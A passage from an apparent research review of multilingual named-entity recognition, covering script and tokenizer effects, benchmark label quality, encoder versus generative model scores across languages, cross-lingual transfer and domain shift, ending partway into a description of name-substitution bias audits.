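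Gopal and colleagues tested how much spelling matters by asking models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to the same person. When asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognized 35.1% of matching pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari. Much of the drop came from a bias towards answering "no". Adding a fixed amount to the model's score for "yes" raised its average accuracy over matching and non-matching Devanagari pairs from 52.5% to 87.9%.

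When a program converted the Devanagari names into Latin letters, they fell from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, but accuracy did not reliably improve. It did improve with the usual Latin spelling. The program had written "gamdhi" for Gandhi, which is close but unfamiliar. The task was matching names rather than finding them in text, so the results apply most directly to record linkage. Researchers who romanize names automatically before linking records may lose matches.

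Writing a whole text in Latin letters instead of its native script can also reduce accuracy. *Script Gap* (2025) tested how well language models sorted the same health messages in Indian languages, once in the native script and once romanized. Their F1 was 5.4 points lower on average for the romanized versions.

### The same language in two scripts

Comparing two languages cannot separate the effect of script from the effects of grammar and training text. *The Script Tax* (Dixit and Dixit, 2026) therefore compares sentences with the same content in two writing systems, using mBERT and XLM-R. Text in one script took 6.73 to 6.85 tokens per word, and text in the other took 2.10 to 2.35. The paper reports this as a 3.4-fold increase, although the averages give ratios of about 2.9 and 3.3.

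On the same hardware, the models processed 3.8 sentences per second in the compact script and 0.23 in the other, which is 16.5 times slower. The computation needed for attention, the operation that relates each token to the others, grows roughly with the square of the text's length. That could explain a slowdown of at most about 12 times, so something else must have contributed.

Dixit and Dixit also measured how well each model predicted hidden text, in bits per character, where lower is better. Error per token would be misleading, because a fragment is easier to guess than a whole word. In the fragmented script, the figure was 19.7% higher for mBERT and 47.1% higher for XLM-R.

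These results provide little evidence about names, because the study did not measure NER. It also doesn't identify the language or the scripts. Converting the text to the other script and back introduced errors in about 31% of characters. Dixit and Dixit consider this accurate enough to rule out conversion errors as the main cause, but with so many errors, the models may have performed poorly because the text was misspelled.

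Ebing and colleagues ran a better-controlled test that included NER. Existing models were trained on far more text in some scripts than in others, so the researchers trained new encoders for six languages. For each language, one encoder used text in the native script and two used romanized versions of the same documents, with the same computing budget and a separate tokenizer for each. One romanization program, URoman, uses only plain Latin letters, while the other, UConv, keeps accents and tone marks. Vietnamese already uses Latin letters, so URoman only removes its marks. The figures are F1 scores on WikiANN, which has silver-standard (automatically generated) labels.

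| | Native script | URoman | UConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 89.7 | 89.6 | 89.3 |
| Hindi | 90.1 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Russian | 87.3 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| Vietnamese | 90.5 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Chinese | 75.4 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| Japanese | 65.9 | 59.7 | 63.4 |

Romanizing Arabic, Hindi and Russian text made almost no difference to NER accuracy. For Arabic, URoman reduced the number of tokens by about 7% without changing accuracy. Chinese and Japanese lost several points because romanization merges characters that share a pronunciation but have different meanings. The native-script scores for Arabic and Hindi, which have no capital letters, show that a model can find names accurately without them, at least in Wikipedia text. Capitals may still help, but these scores can't settle that because the test sets differ between languages.

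### Languages or design choices

Some researchers have argued that languages with many word endings are harder to model because each word takes many forms, and each form appears less often in the training data. Others argue that models handle these languages badly because developers chose tokenizers and training data that suit English.

Shani and colleagues mainly attribute differences in performance between languages to tokenization and training data rather than to the complexity of the languages themselves. They describe a 2018 comparison of 21 languages in which models did worse on languages with more inflection, but the effect largely disappeared when the researchers reduced words to their dictionary forms. Later studies found that a language's complexity predicts performance much less well after controlling for tokenization and the effective amount of training text. Splitting words between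 stems and endings also narrows the gap between languages.

The byte counts above also affect training data. If developers give every language the same number of tokens, a language with high fertility (more tokens per word) gets less content. Shani and colleagues therefore recommend measuring training text in bytes or units of meaning instead of tokens.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a design choice. Shani and colleagues count the amount of training text as one. Developers can choose how much Hindi to take from the web, but for many languages there is little text to take. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence in their review comes mostly from pretrained models and standard datasets, which may underrepresent such languages. Most of the studies also measure how well models predict text, and the reviewers warn that good prediction does not guarantee good results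 on other tasks.

It's worth testing several tools if the obstacle is a tool's design, since another could do better on the same language, whereas every tool should struggle if the obstacle is the language itself. The results of Ebing and colleagues favour the design explanation for Arabic, Hindi and Russian, since encoders trained on enough text in each language found names about equally well in either script.

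### Fertility and OpenAI's Privacy Filter

If fertility explained the accuracy gaps, a model should get steadily worse as fertility rises. The Privacy Filter is a reasonable place to look for this effect. Each of its eight layers relates a token only to the 128 tokens on either side, which is about 91 words of English but only 53 of Bengali, at the fertilities below. (Stacking the layers extends this reach.)

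In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the filter without further training on MultiCoNER v2, a named-entity recognition benchmark in 12 languages. He or she kept only people's names and used exact matching. The last column shows OpenAI's own results on synthetic text containing many kinds of personal information.

| Language | Script | Fertility | F1, names in MultiCoNER | F1, OpenAI's synthetic tests |
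|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.40 | 0.397 | 0.934 |
| Portuguese | Latin | – | 0.07 | 0.933 |
| Italian | Latin | – | 0.05 | 0.921 |
| Hausa | Latin | – | – | 0.758 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 1.46 | 0.138 | 0.917 |
| Persian | Arabic | 1.65 | 0.038 | – |
| Arabic | Arabic | – | – | 0.878 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 1.94 | 0.268 | 0.886 |
| Ukrainian | Cyrillic | 2.16 | 0.027 | – |
| Russian | Cyrillic | – | – | 0.895 |
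| Bengali | Bengali | 2.42 | 0.198 | 0.863 |

In Uppala's results, F1 does not consistently fall as tokenizer fertility rises. Persian has lower fertility than Hindi but only a seventh of its F1. Bengali has the highest fertility of all, yet its F1 is seven times Ukrainian's. Among the five non-Latin languages, the rank correlation between fertility and F1 is 0.1. If fertility explained the differences in F1, the correlation would be close to −1.

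Uppala concludes that these results falsify fertility as a general explanation, but they show only that fertility alone does not determine accuracy, not that it has no effect. Uppala tested one language in each non-Latin script, so the results cannot separate the effect of the script from other features of the language. The Chinese figure is also doubtful, because Uppala counted tokens per space-separated word and Chinese does not put spaces between words.

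Script does not explain the results either. Uppala's average for Latin-script languages is 0.212, but Italian and Portuguese score close to Persian. Uppala thinks the most plausible remaining explanation is the amount of training text in each language, but cannot measure that amount directly.

MultiCoNER is also a poor match for the filter. Most of its names belong to public figures, while OpenAI trained the filter to mark private persons. If the filter correctly leaves a famous politician's name unmarked, the benchmark counts a miss. Uppala argues that keeping only people's names removes any mismatch between the benchmark's categories and the filter's, but the difference between public and private people remains. The English results fit this concern. Most of the names the filter marked were correct (precision 0.677), but it left most names unmarked (recall 0.281).

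OpenAI reports much higher scores in its model card, including 0.878 for Arabic, 0.895 for Russian and 0.758 for Hausa. For most languages in the last column, it used GPT models to generate roughly 950 short texts containing personal information. The English and Italian figures come from an existing synthetic benchmark, PII-Masking-300k.

Both sets of results can be correct because they measure different things. Portuguese scores 0.933 in one test and 0.07 in the other, so most of that difference must come from the tests. The synthetic texts resemble the data the filter learned from, while MultiCoNER contains encyclopedic text. The synthetic texts also contain email addresses, phone numbers and account numbers, which look similar in every language. Uppala's average F1 across English datasets with several kinds of personal information was 0.78 for email addresses, 0.76 for phone numbers and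 0.40 for people's names. The overall score in Arabic could therefore be high even if the filter recognizes Arabic names poorly. OpenAI does not break down its scores for each language by type of information.

OpenAI tested Arabic and Russian, while Uppala tested Persian and Ukrainian, which use the same two scripts. Neither result shows how well the filter would find the names of Persian-speaking participants in an interview.

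OpenAI ran another synthetic test in which a clue to the type of information came just before the information itself, as in "This is my home landline number". The filter's recall was 0.956 in English and between 0.715 and 0.821 in the 11 other languages. The gap may be smaller than this, because OpenAI also reports a recall of 0.863 for English examples of the same kind, and both English figures come from sets of 1,181 examples. Turkish and Indonesian, which use the Latin script, had the lowest recall, below Russian and Hindi. Hausa, usually written in Latin letters, also had the lowest F1 in the other synthetic test. OpenAI warns that accuracy may drop for non-Latin scripts, but its own figures suggest that a Latin script is not a reliable sign of high accuracy.

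### Changing the input

Developers can add a missing script to an existing model. An early attempt, *UNKs Everywhere* (2020), gave mBERT new tokenizers and tested how well it identified grammatical links between words. In Amharic, the share of words linked to the right word rose from 7.3% to 34.0% at best.

Zheng applied a similar approach to NER in February 2026. For each language, Zheng built a new vocabulary from text in that language, adding 21,000 to 26,000 tokens to mBERT. Each new token needs a starting vector, and Zheng compared random vectors with averages of the vectors of similar English words, identified with the help of a bilingual dictionary. Zheng then trained the model on more text in the language before training it on NER.

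| NER F1 | Unmodified mBERT | New vocabulary, random vectors | New vocabulary, dictionary-based vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0 | 41.04 | 42.15 |
| Sinhala | 0 | 25.00 | 25.44 |
| Uyghur | 13.48 | 33.72 | 36.68 |
| Maltese | 50.95 | 56.20 | 62.88 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 48.39 | 49.08 | 50.92 |
| Mean | 22.56 | 41.01 | 43.61 |

Most of the improvement came from the new tokens and the extra text, while the dictionary added only 2.6 points on average. Each test set has just 100 sentences with silver labels, so small differences may be due to chance. Maltese results improved further, from 62.88 to 65.03, when Zheng used a smaller collection of Wikipedia text for the extra training. The test sentences also come from Wikipedia, so the gain may not carry over to interviews.

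Even after expansion, an F1 of 42 in Amharic is too low for most research. Zheng did not compare the expanded models with XLM-R, whose vocabulary already includes the Amharic script. Researchers working in Amharic would do better to start with XLM-R. Expansion is worth considering for languages whose script no available encoder covers.

Byte-level and character-level models avoid the problem of characters missing from the vocabulary. Shani and colleagues report that such models narrow the gaps between languages, but the models need longer sequences and more computing power. Some inequality also remains, since ByT5 still splits गांधी into 15 tokens and Gandhi into 6. Newer encodings are meant to correct this by replacing UTF-8 with codes that take similar amounts of space in every script.

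Phonetic tokenization replaces spelling with pronunciation. Miletić, Kallini and Shutova (2026), in *Phonemes to the Rescue*, converted text in 24 languages and 14 scripts into the International Phonetic Alphabet, which has about 200 symbols, and trained matching tokenizers on the phonetic and ordinary versions. The phonetic tokenizers usually cut text into fewer pieces. The improvement was greatest for scripts absent from the tokenizers' training data, including those of Amharic and Burmese. The phonetic tokenizers did slightly worse on English, French and a few other well-covered languages.

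Small language models trained on the phonetic text were about as accurate as those trained on ordinary text at judging whether one sentence followed from another or whether two sentences meant the same thing. Miletić and colleagues did not test NER, but they cite earlier studies in which phonetic text improved it. Phonetic text could help a model connect a name written in two scripts, but it drops capital letters and depends on software that predicts pronunciation from spelling. That software cannot always tell how to pronounce a word, especially a foreign or unusual name.

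## Recognition accuracy by language

A fine-tuned XLM-R finds names in English news with an F1 of about 94 out of 100, but its F1 in Odia is about 11 after training on 5,000 labelled sentences. The table below gives scores for twelve languages. For each one, researchers fine-tuned the base or large version of XLM-R on labelled sentences in that language and tested it on other sentences.

The scores come from five studies. Lignos, Holley and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages*, measured accuracy in Hausa, Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Amharic on news from the first MasakhaNER dataset. Ehsan and Solorio (2026), in *A Scalable Framework for Automated NER Annotation Correction in Low-Resource Languages*, measured accuracy in Urdu and Sindhi on test sentences they had checked by hand. Asiimwe, Meyer and Buys (2026), in *RunyaNER*, built the first public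 NER dataset for Runyankore, a Bantu language spoken by more than two million people in western Uganda. Falola, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *YoNER*, tested Yoruba, with English for comparison. The scores for Malayalam, Hindi and Odia come from *Generative vs. Encoder Models for Multilingual NER*, which covers eleven Indian languages in the Naamapadam dataset. The researchers had a single graphics processor, so they used at most 5,000 training and 500 test sentences per language.

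| Language | F1 of fine-tuned XLM-R | Test data | Study | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.7 | CoNLL (news) | Falola and colleagues | April 2026 |
| Hausa | 90.5 | MasakhaNER (news) | Lignos and colleagues | 2022 |
| Sindhi | 87.9 | SiNER | Ehsan and Solorio | September 2026 |
| Swahili | 87.9 | MasakhaNER (news) | Lignos and colleagues | 2022 |
| Urdu | 84.6 | MK-PUCIT | Ehsan and Solorio | September 2026 |
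| Yoruba | 84.1 | MasakhaNER 2.0 (news) | Falola and colleagues | April 2026 |
| Runyankore | 81.0 | RunyaNER (mixed) | Asiimwe and colleagues | September 2026 |
| Malayalam | 74.0 | Naamapadam (news) | *Generative vs. Encoder Models* | August 2026 |
| Kinyarwanda | 73.9 | MasakhaNER (news) | Lignos and colleagues | 2022 |
| Amharic | 70.6 | MasakhaNER (news) | Lignos and colleagues | 2022 |
| Hindi | 67.5 | Naamapadam (news) | *Generative vs. Encoder Models* | August 2026 |
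| Odia | 10.6 | Naamapadam (news) | *Generative vs. Encoder Models* | August 2026 |

A gap of ten points between two languages can come entirely from the tests, so the order of the rows does not show which languages are hardest. Hindi scores below Amharic, although far more Hindi text and labelled data exist. Naamapadam has almost a million labelled Hindi sentences, of which the researchers used 5,000. In Ebing and colleagues' comparison of scripts, an encoder reached 90.1 in Hindi, but it was tested on WikiANN. Yoruba has two scores: 84.1 on MasakhaNER 2.0, and 78.2 when Lignos and colleagues trained and tested XLM-R on the first MasakhaNER, which has about a third as much Yoruba text.

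### Comparing scores across languages

The type of text can matter as much as the language. Falola and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R-large on four English collections. Its F1 was 93.7 on news, 91.4 on broadcast conversation, 82.7 on Wikipedia and 63.1 on weblogs. The gap of about 31 points between news and weblogs is larger than the gap between English and Amharic in the table.

Some types of name are also harder to find than others, and collections contain them in different proportions. In Runyankore, the best encoder scored 88 on places, 83 on persons, 77 on dates and 73 on organizations. Blevins and colleagues also found that XLM-R did worst on organizations in Universal NER. In that collection's new Swedish set, which contains fiction, nonfiction and speech, 74% of the names are of persons and 8% are of organizations. In its Romanian legal documents, 10% are of persons and 68% are of organizations.

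Suppose a tool found 90% of persons, 80% of places and 60% of organizations in both languages. Its overall recall would be

$$0.736 \times 0.9 + 0.185 \times 0.8 + 0.079 \times 0.6 = 0.86$$

in Swedish and

$$0.099 \times 0.9 + 0.217 \times 0.8 + 0.684 \times 0.6 = 0.67$$

in Romanian. The 19-point gap would come only from what the documents are about.

Annotation rules also differ. Under Universal NER's guidelines, annotators label geopolitical entities as organizations, while other collections label them as places or decide case by case. Some corpora in OpenNER label a company's name as a place when the sentence is about its physical site, while others label it as an organization. *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?* (Golde, Haller and Akbik, 2026) describes a case in Shona, a Bantu language of Zimbabwe, where the model's answers were linguistically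 plausible but counted as errors because the annotators had marked the boundaries of names differently.

Annotators who follow the same rules still disagree, which limits how high a model can meaningfully score. Researchers usually measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Three Yoruba speakers labelled the YoNER texts and mostly agreed about which words belonged to names, but often disagreed about where a name began or ended. Their kappa for whole names ranged from 0.61 on radio transcripts to 0.30 on film dialogue.

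Agreement figures, like F1 scores, are hard to compare across projects. *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022) reports a kappa above 0.9 for all 20 of its languages, but these figures were calculated after language coordinators had settled disagreements with the annotators. For Nigerian Pidgin, kappa was 0.648 before those discussions and 0.966 after.

### WikiANN and the cost of silver labels

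WikiANN has labels in 282 languages, many of which have no other NER data. Its developers carried labels over from English to other languages through the links between Wikipedia's language editions, then refined them with models trained on the first results. Lignos and colleagues object to using WikiANN as a benchmark because a high score shows only how closely a model reproduces the output of that automatic process.

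Lignos and colleagues found hundreds of clear errors in the English portion alone. The labels mark "Independently released" as an organization, "were promoted" as a place, and "a twelve-year-old passenger was found alive and" as a person. The researchers concede that such errors might affect less than 1% of the English data, but add that human annotators rarely make them and that human annotation comes with agreement figures that show how hard the task was.

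The text in WikiANN is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to predict accuracy on interviews. Of its 3,438 Yoruba "sentences", 2,285 consist of a single name. Names make up 62% of its Yoruba words, compared with 11% in MasakhaNER 2.0, even though the latter figure includes dates. In Swahili the shares are 57% and 13%. A recognizer that marked almost every word as a name would get many of these lines right, so its score would be a poor guide to its false alarms in ordinary prose.

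Many researchers use a smaller version of the dataset with 176 languages, because a popular software library distributes it. Its sentences were sampled to make places, organizations and people appear about equally often, so the mix of types no longer reflects any real collection of text. It also omits languages that had too few names of one type, including Hausa and Wolof.

Lignos and colleagues then tested whether silver labels help as additional training data. They trained XLM-R on MasakhaNER alone and on MasakhaNER plus all the WikiANN data in the same language, with ten runs of each. Across seven languages, adding WikiANN lowered F1 by about half a point on average. Only the changes in Amharic (from 70.6 to 69.0) and Igbo (from 86.4 to 85.4) were statistically significant at the 5% level. When they instead pooled the human labels of all ten MasakhaNER languages, F1 rose in nine of the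 ten, by 1.3 points on average.

WikiANN still has some use despite these results. Lignos and colleagues consider it better than nothing for languages without human labels, and a comparison of two models on the same WikiANN sentences is more reliable than an absolute score.

Lists of names used for training or look-up need similar care. Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, is an attractive source because it has names in hundreds of languages. But when Lignos and colleagues examined it, it had only 539 names in Tigrinya, and only 269 of those were in the language's Ge'ez script. In Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of the Canadian Arctic, 97% of 25,222 names were identical to the English ones, and the researchers suspect that automated accounts copied them.

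Human-labelled data can be incomplete too. Ehsan and Solorio estimated that annotators had left about 20% of the names unlabelled in the training data for Urdu, 11% in Sindhi and 7% in Shahmukhi, the form of Punjabi that people in Pakistan write in an Arabic-based script. In the Sindhi data, the estimate for organizations was 60%. (They obtained these estimates by searching the text for known names, which can also pick up ordinary words, so the figures are rough.)

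A model trained on data with missing name labels learns to leave names unmarked. On Sindhi sentences that Ehsan and Solorio checked by hand, XLM-R-large reached a precision of 93.5 but a recall of only 80.8. After they filled in missing labels through several rounds of automatic correction and retrained the model, F1 on the test sentences rose from 84.6 to 88.6 in Urdu, from 81.3 to 82.7 in Shahmukhi and from 87.9 to 89.4 in Sindhi.

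### Fine-tuned encoders and generative models

Comparing two models on the same sentences avoids most of these difficulties. Several studies have compared encoders fine-tuned on labeled data in the target language with generative language models.

| Test | Fine-tuned encoder | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| 52 languages in OpenNER, mean | 84.9 (Glot500) | 60.7 (QwQ 32B, five examples) |
| Urdu | 84.6 (XLM-R-large) | 76.1 (GPT-4o, five examples) |
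| Shahmukhi | 81.3 (XLM-R-large) | 70.6 (GPT-4o, five examples) |
| Sindhi | 87.9 (XLM-R-large) | 76.9 (GPT-4o, five examples) |
| Telugu | 66.2 (XLM-R) | 58.7 (Gemma-2 2B, fine-tuned) |
| Hindi | 67.5 (mBERT and XLM-R) | 52.0 (Gemma-2 2B, fine-tuned) |
| Malayalam | 74.0 (XLM-R) | 33.9 (Gemma-2 2B, fine-tuned) |
| Assamese | 41.3 (mBERT) | 45.5 (Gemma-2 2B, fine-tuned) |

The first row comes from Palen-Michel and colleagues, who reduced the entity types in every corpus to persons, places and organizations. Aya-Expanse, a 32-billion-parameter model that supports 23 languages, had a mean of 60.6, about the same as QwQ.

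The last four rows come from the Naamapadam study, in which encoders outperformed generative models in ten of the eleven languages. The exception was Assamese, but its test set has only 51 sentences, and the researchers treat that result as a tie. The largest generative model had about two billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about the large models that most people use. The paper is also inconsistent about how the researchers adapted the generative models. A note to the results indicates that these models generated text only for Hindi and used a classifier for the other languages, but the discussion of Odia describes generated text.

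In a sample of 200 Hindi sentences, invalid label sequences accounted for 18 to 34% of the generative models' errors. The researchers recorded none for encoders and called them immune, but the SeqScore comparison found such sequences in the output of both mBERT and XLM-R. Missed names made up a similar share of errors for both kinds of model, at 31% for encoders and 29% for generative models.

GPT-4o's lower F1 in the three Pakistani languages hides a more useful result. On the validation sentences, its recall was nearly the same as that of XLM-R-large trained on the original labels:

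| | XLM-R-large, precision | GPT-4o, precision | XLM-R-large, recall | GPT-4o, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 80.6 | 75.1 | 72.5 | 73.2 |
| Shahmukhi | 81.7 | 67.3 | 77.2 | 78.6 |
| Sindhi | 93.5 | 67.2 | 80.8 | 79.9 |

Almost the whole gap between the encoder and GPT-4o in Sindhi came from false alarms. The encoder is clearly better for counting names in Sindhi. If the two were used to find names to remove, they would miss about equally many, and GPT-4o would also remove more harmless words.

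Larger commercial models have not closed the gap in the published tests. When Blevins and colleagues tested three prompted models, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, with a mean F1 of 49.7 measured against the labels of the person who had labelled the most documents in each dataset. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored lower, while human annotators reached 74.1 against one another. Agreement was strong in Greek and low in Czech, so the amount of text available in a language did not predict the result. The researchers did not try to improve the prompts, so the models might do better with prompts written for the task.

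*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, July 2025) compared prompted language models with fine-tuned encoders and T5-style models on 15 tasks in 64 African languages. All the prompted models performed worse than the fine-tuned baselines. The gap between English and African languages was smaller for closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro than for open ones. These findings combine results from many tasks, only one of which is NER.

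Results differ without fine-tuning on the target data. In January 2026, Golde and colleagues released OTTER, a zero-shot span detector built on mmBERT. Like GLiNER, it scores spans of text against the requested entity types and keeps those that score above a threshold. Golde and colleagues trained it on FiNERweb and tested it on seven multilingual benchmarks without using any of the benchmarks' training sentences. They also ran Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and GPT-5 on the same benchmarks.

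| Benchmark | OTTER | Qwen3-32B | Gemma3-27B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MasakhaNER 2.0 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 59.4 | 38.8 |
| Universal NER | 66.0 | 68.1 | 74.2 | 46.8 |
| PAN-X (WikiANN labels) | 60.2 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 47.7 |
| MultiNERD | 65.3 | 61.7 | 64.6 | 49.6 |
| MultiCoNER v1 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 42.8 | 26.7 |
| MultiCoNER v2 | 24.9 | 34.9 | 37.3 | 13.3 |
| DynamicNER | 30.0 | 36.5 | 43.4 | 20.4 |
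| Mean | 48.9 | 50.3 | 54.3 | 34.7 |

OTTER nearly matches Qwen3-32B and trails Gemma3-27B by about five points, although it is roughly 90 times smaller. It beats both on PAN-X and MultiNERD, but Golde and colleagues chose its design partly by its results on validation sentences from those two benchmarks, which may have helped it. The large models lead most clearly on MultiCoNER v2 and DynamicNER, which require finer distinctions between entity types. Gemma3-27B was also one of the two models that labelled FiNERweb, so OTTER was trained partly on its labels. Golde and colleagues were surprised by GPT-5's low scores and do not explain them.

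OTTER needs 1.4 GB of graphics memory and processes a passage in about 18 milliseconds, so researchers can run it on their own computers without sending confidential transcripts elsewhere.

All of these zero-shot scores are far below what fine-tuning achieves. Fine-tuned encoders reach 84 to 89 on the Yoruba part of MasakhaNER 2.0, while Gemma3-27B averages 59.4 across the whole benchmark. A large prompted model matches or beats a small general-purpose detector when no labelled sentences exist, but scores lower than an encoder trained on a few thousand of them. None of the studies above tested a model released in 2026, so the current gap may be smaller.

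### Borrowing labels from another language

Researchers without labelled sentences in their language can use another language's labels. Suppose the texts are in Runyankore and the labels in Luganda, a related language of Uganda. Transfer then works in four steps:

1. Pretraining on many languages teaches the encoder to give similar vectors to words with similar uses, even when the words belong to different languages.
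2. The researcher fine-tunes the encoder on labelled Luganda sentences. The classifier learns which regions of the vector space contain persons, places and so on.
3. The researcher runs the model unchanged on Runyankore text. A Runyankore word whose vector falls in the region for persons gets that label.
4. Errors arise where Runyankore names fall outside the regions learned from Luganda, or where the model relies on a clue that does not hold in Runyankore.

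Capital letters help a model find names in English, but this clue can fail in other languages. Shona, Xhosa and Zulu writers put the capital after a grammatical prefix, as in "isiZulu". Adelani and colleagues point out that this may limit transfer from languages that don't do this.

Researchers often use English as the source language because it has the most labelled data. Adelani and colleagues tested other sources for 20 African languages and found that choosing the best source for each raised zero-shot F1 by an average of 14 points compared with English. That gain is an upper limit for researchers with no labelled data in the target language, because they would need labelled sentences to test which source is best.

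Asiimwe and colleagues examined how to choose without that knowledge. They labelled 30,007 Runyankore sentences containing 5,511 names, and fine-tuned three encoders separately on each of the 20 MasakhaNER 2.0 languages. The mean F1 on Runyankore was 58.4 with Kinyarwanda as the training language, 54.6 with Luganda, 40.2 with Hausa, 23.3 with Nigerian Pidgin and 5.8 with Ghomálá'. Kinyarwanda and Luganda are closely related to Runyankore and spoken nearby. The results may slightly favour Luganda because the researchers used a model trained partly on Luganda to suggest labels, which a single native speaker then corrected. Any errors the speaker missed would resemble that model's output.

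They compared four ways of predicting which source will work. LinguaMeta, a database, records facts such as a language's script and region. URIEL, another database, describes its grammar and sounds. The other two methods use the encoder's own vectors. In the simpler one, the researchers average the vectors of all names of a given type $t$ in each language, and measure the angle between the averages:

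$$\text{similarity}_t(\ell) = \cos\left(\bar{h}_t^{\,\text{Runyankore}},\ \bar{h}_t^{\,\ell}\right)$$

Here $\bar{h}_t^{\,\ell}$ is the mean vector of the names of type $t$ in language $\ell$. The last method, sliced Wasserstein distance, compares how the vectors are spread out, not only their averages.

| Method | Needs labelled Runyankore | First choice | F1 from first choice | F1 from top four together |
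|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinguaMeta | No | Kinyarwanda | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| URIEL | No | Luganda | 54.6 | 58.0 |
| Mean vectors | Yes | Kinyarwanda | 58.4 | 64.1 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | Yes | Twi | 43.4 | 55.8 |

Asiimwe and colleagues conclude that the vector methods predict transfer best, because their rankings of all 20 languages correlate most strongly with the results. For mBERT, the rank correlation was 0.64 for sliced Wasserstein distance and 0.24 for LinguaMeta. But these figures are optimistic, as the researchers acknowledge, because they come from the encoder layer with the strongest correlation. A good overall ranking also does not guarantee a good first choice. The top-ranked language under sliced Wasserstein distance was Twi, a language of Ghana, which transferred 15 points worse than Kinyarwanda.

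For a researcher with no labels, the simplest method was to use the four languages ranked highest in LinguaMeta, which scored within one point of the best method, selecting four languages by their mean vectors. Combining several related sources also worked better than using any single one.

When labelled data exist in the target language, the choice of an additional training language hardly matters. The three encoders scored 80.3 to 82.6 when trained on 15,001 labelled Runyankore sentences alone. Adding one more language, whichever it was, gave a mean between 80.7 and 81.9. Even Ghomálá', which was useless on its own, did almost no harm.

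OpenNER shows the same benefit from shared training on a larger scale. When Palen-Michel and colleagues trained one model on all languages instead of a separate model for each, Glot500's mean F1 rose from 82.1 to 84.9 and XLM-R's from 83.1 to 84.2. Less-resourced languages improved most, while many well-resourced languages still did best with separate models.

Zero-shot detectors also depend on transfer, since their training data may not include the user's language. Golde and colleagues found that fine-tuning XLM-R on an English-only dataset changed 39% of its vocabulary entries, while fine-tuning on FiNERweb, which covers 91 languages, changed over 94%. The entries that English-only training did not change included many pieces of words in other scripts. Training on FiNERweb gave clearly better results in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and slightly worse ones in languages written in the Latin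 script.

A detector's best threshold also depends on the language. Golde and colleagues found that it was between 0.45 and 0.60 for languages in the Latin script, but between 0.25 and 0.30 for Chinese and Japanese, whose text the tokenizer cuts into more pieces. A user who sets one threshold to suit English will therefore miss more Chinese and Japanese names than necessary. For this reason, OTTER uses 0.3 for every language.

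### Names that are new to the model

An overall score combines names that also occur in the training sentences with names that do not. A recognizer can memorize the first kind, such as a president or a capital city, but it has to work out the second from spelling and context. If a share $s$ of the test names also occurs in training, overall recall is

$$R = s\,R_{\text{seen}} + (1-s)\,R_{\text{new}}$$

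If half the names in a test set appeared in a tool's training data, and the tool finds 95% of these but only 75% of the rest, its published recall would be 85%. Interview participants are mostly private people whose names never appear in a news corpus, so the relevant figure for them would be 75%.

The scores in the tables above do not separate the two kinds of name, so the size of this effect in each language is unknown, but the way researchers build test sets suggests that it matters. Adelani and colleagues split each language's news sentences into 70% for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing, so the same politicians and cities are likely to appear in all three parts. Yet most names are rare, and in Naamapadam more than 90% of the distinct names in every language appear fewer than five times.

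### From news to conversation

New names usually come with a new style of text, and YoNER measures the combined effect in Yoruba. Falola and colleagues fine-tuned several encoders on Yoruba news from MasakhaNER 2.0 and tested them on news and five other kinds of text. A newscaster working with them transcribed dialogue from four films, three of which mix Yoruba with another language. The best model on average was a version of AfroXLMR, which is XLM-R with further pretraining, mainly on African languages.

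| Test text | AfroXLMR-large-76L | mBERT | Annotators' agreement on whole names (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 88.0 | 84.3 | – |
| Wikipedia | 77.9 | 70.1 | 0.58 |
| Bible | 77.2 | 61.9 | 0.59 |
| Radio | 70.5 | 76.1 | 0.61 |
| Blogs | 59.1 | 43.4 | 0.40 |
| Film dialogue | 50.7 | 25.7 | 0.30 |

AfroXLMR's F1 is 37 points lower on film dialogue than on news. Part of this drop comes from the labels rather than the model, because the annotators agreed least about film dialogue and blogs. But uncertain labels affect both models equally, and mBERT's F1 drops much further. The two models differ by less than four points on news, so a researcher choosing from news scores alone might pick either, but AfroXLMR's F1 is almost twice as high on film dialogue. Interviews are more like film dialogue and radio talk than news reports, so accuracy on Yoruba interviews is probably closer to the lower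 rows than to the first.

Changing the text type reduced accuracy less than changing the language did. Falola and colleagues also trained a model on English news, with about twice as many sentences as the Yoruba news training data, and tested it on the Yoruba texts. It averaged 64.9, compared with 70.6 for the model trained on Yoruba news, although the 70.6 average includes the test on Yoruba news, the same text type that model was trained on.

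A small number of labelled sentences from a new text type helped only when combined with samples from other types. AfroXLMR trained on 200 blog sentences scored 5.7 on blogs, and trained on 200 sentences of film dialogue it scored 18.8 on film dialogue. Training on the samples from all five text types together raised these scores to 76.1 and 53.7. Falola and colleagues describe this combined training inconsistently, so it may also have included the news sentences. After the combined training, the score on radio was 90.8, higher than any model's score on news, but the score on film dialogue was only three points higher than that of the model trained on news alone.

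## Errors by race, gender and region of the name

Even within one language, a recognizer may find some people's names more reliably than others'. Ordinary test sets are poorly suited to measuring this because names associated with different groups appear in different sentences. If a tool finds fewer Vietnamese names than American ones in a collection of news, the cause may be the names or the stories they appear in. A name-substitution audit isolates the effect of the names by putting names associated with each group into the same sentences and comparing recall.

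### How a name-substitution audit works

An audit has five steps:

1. Build a list of names for each group. The researcher needs a source in which people state their own group, such as loan applications, and keeps only the names that one group uses much more than the others.
2. Match the lists for popularity. Emily is more common in the United States than Neha, so a tool has probably met it more often, and an unmatched comparison would mix the effect of rarity with the effect of origin.
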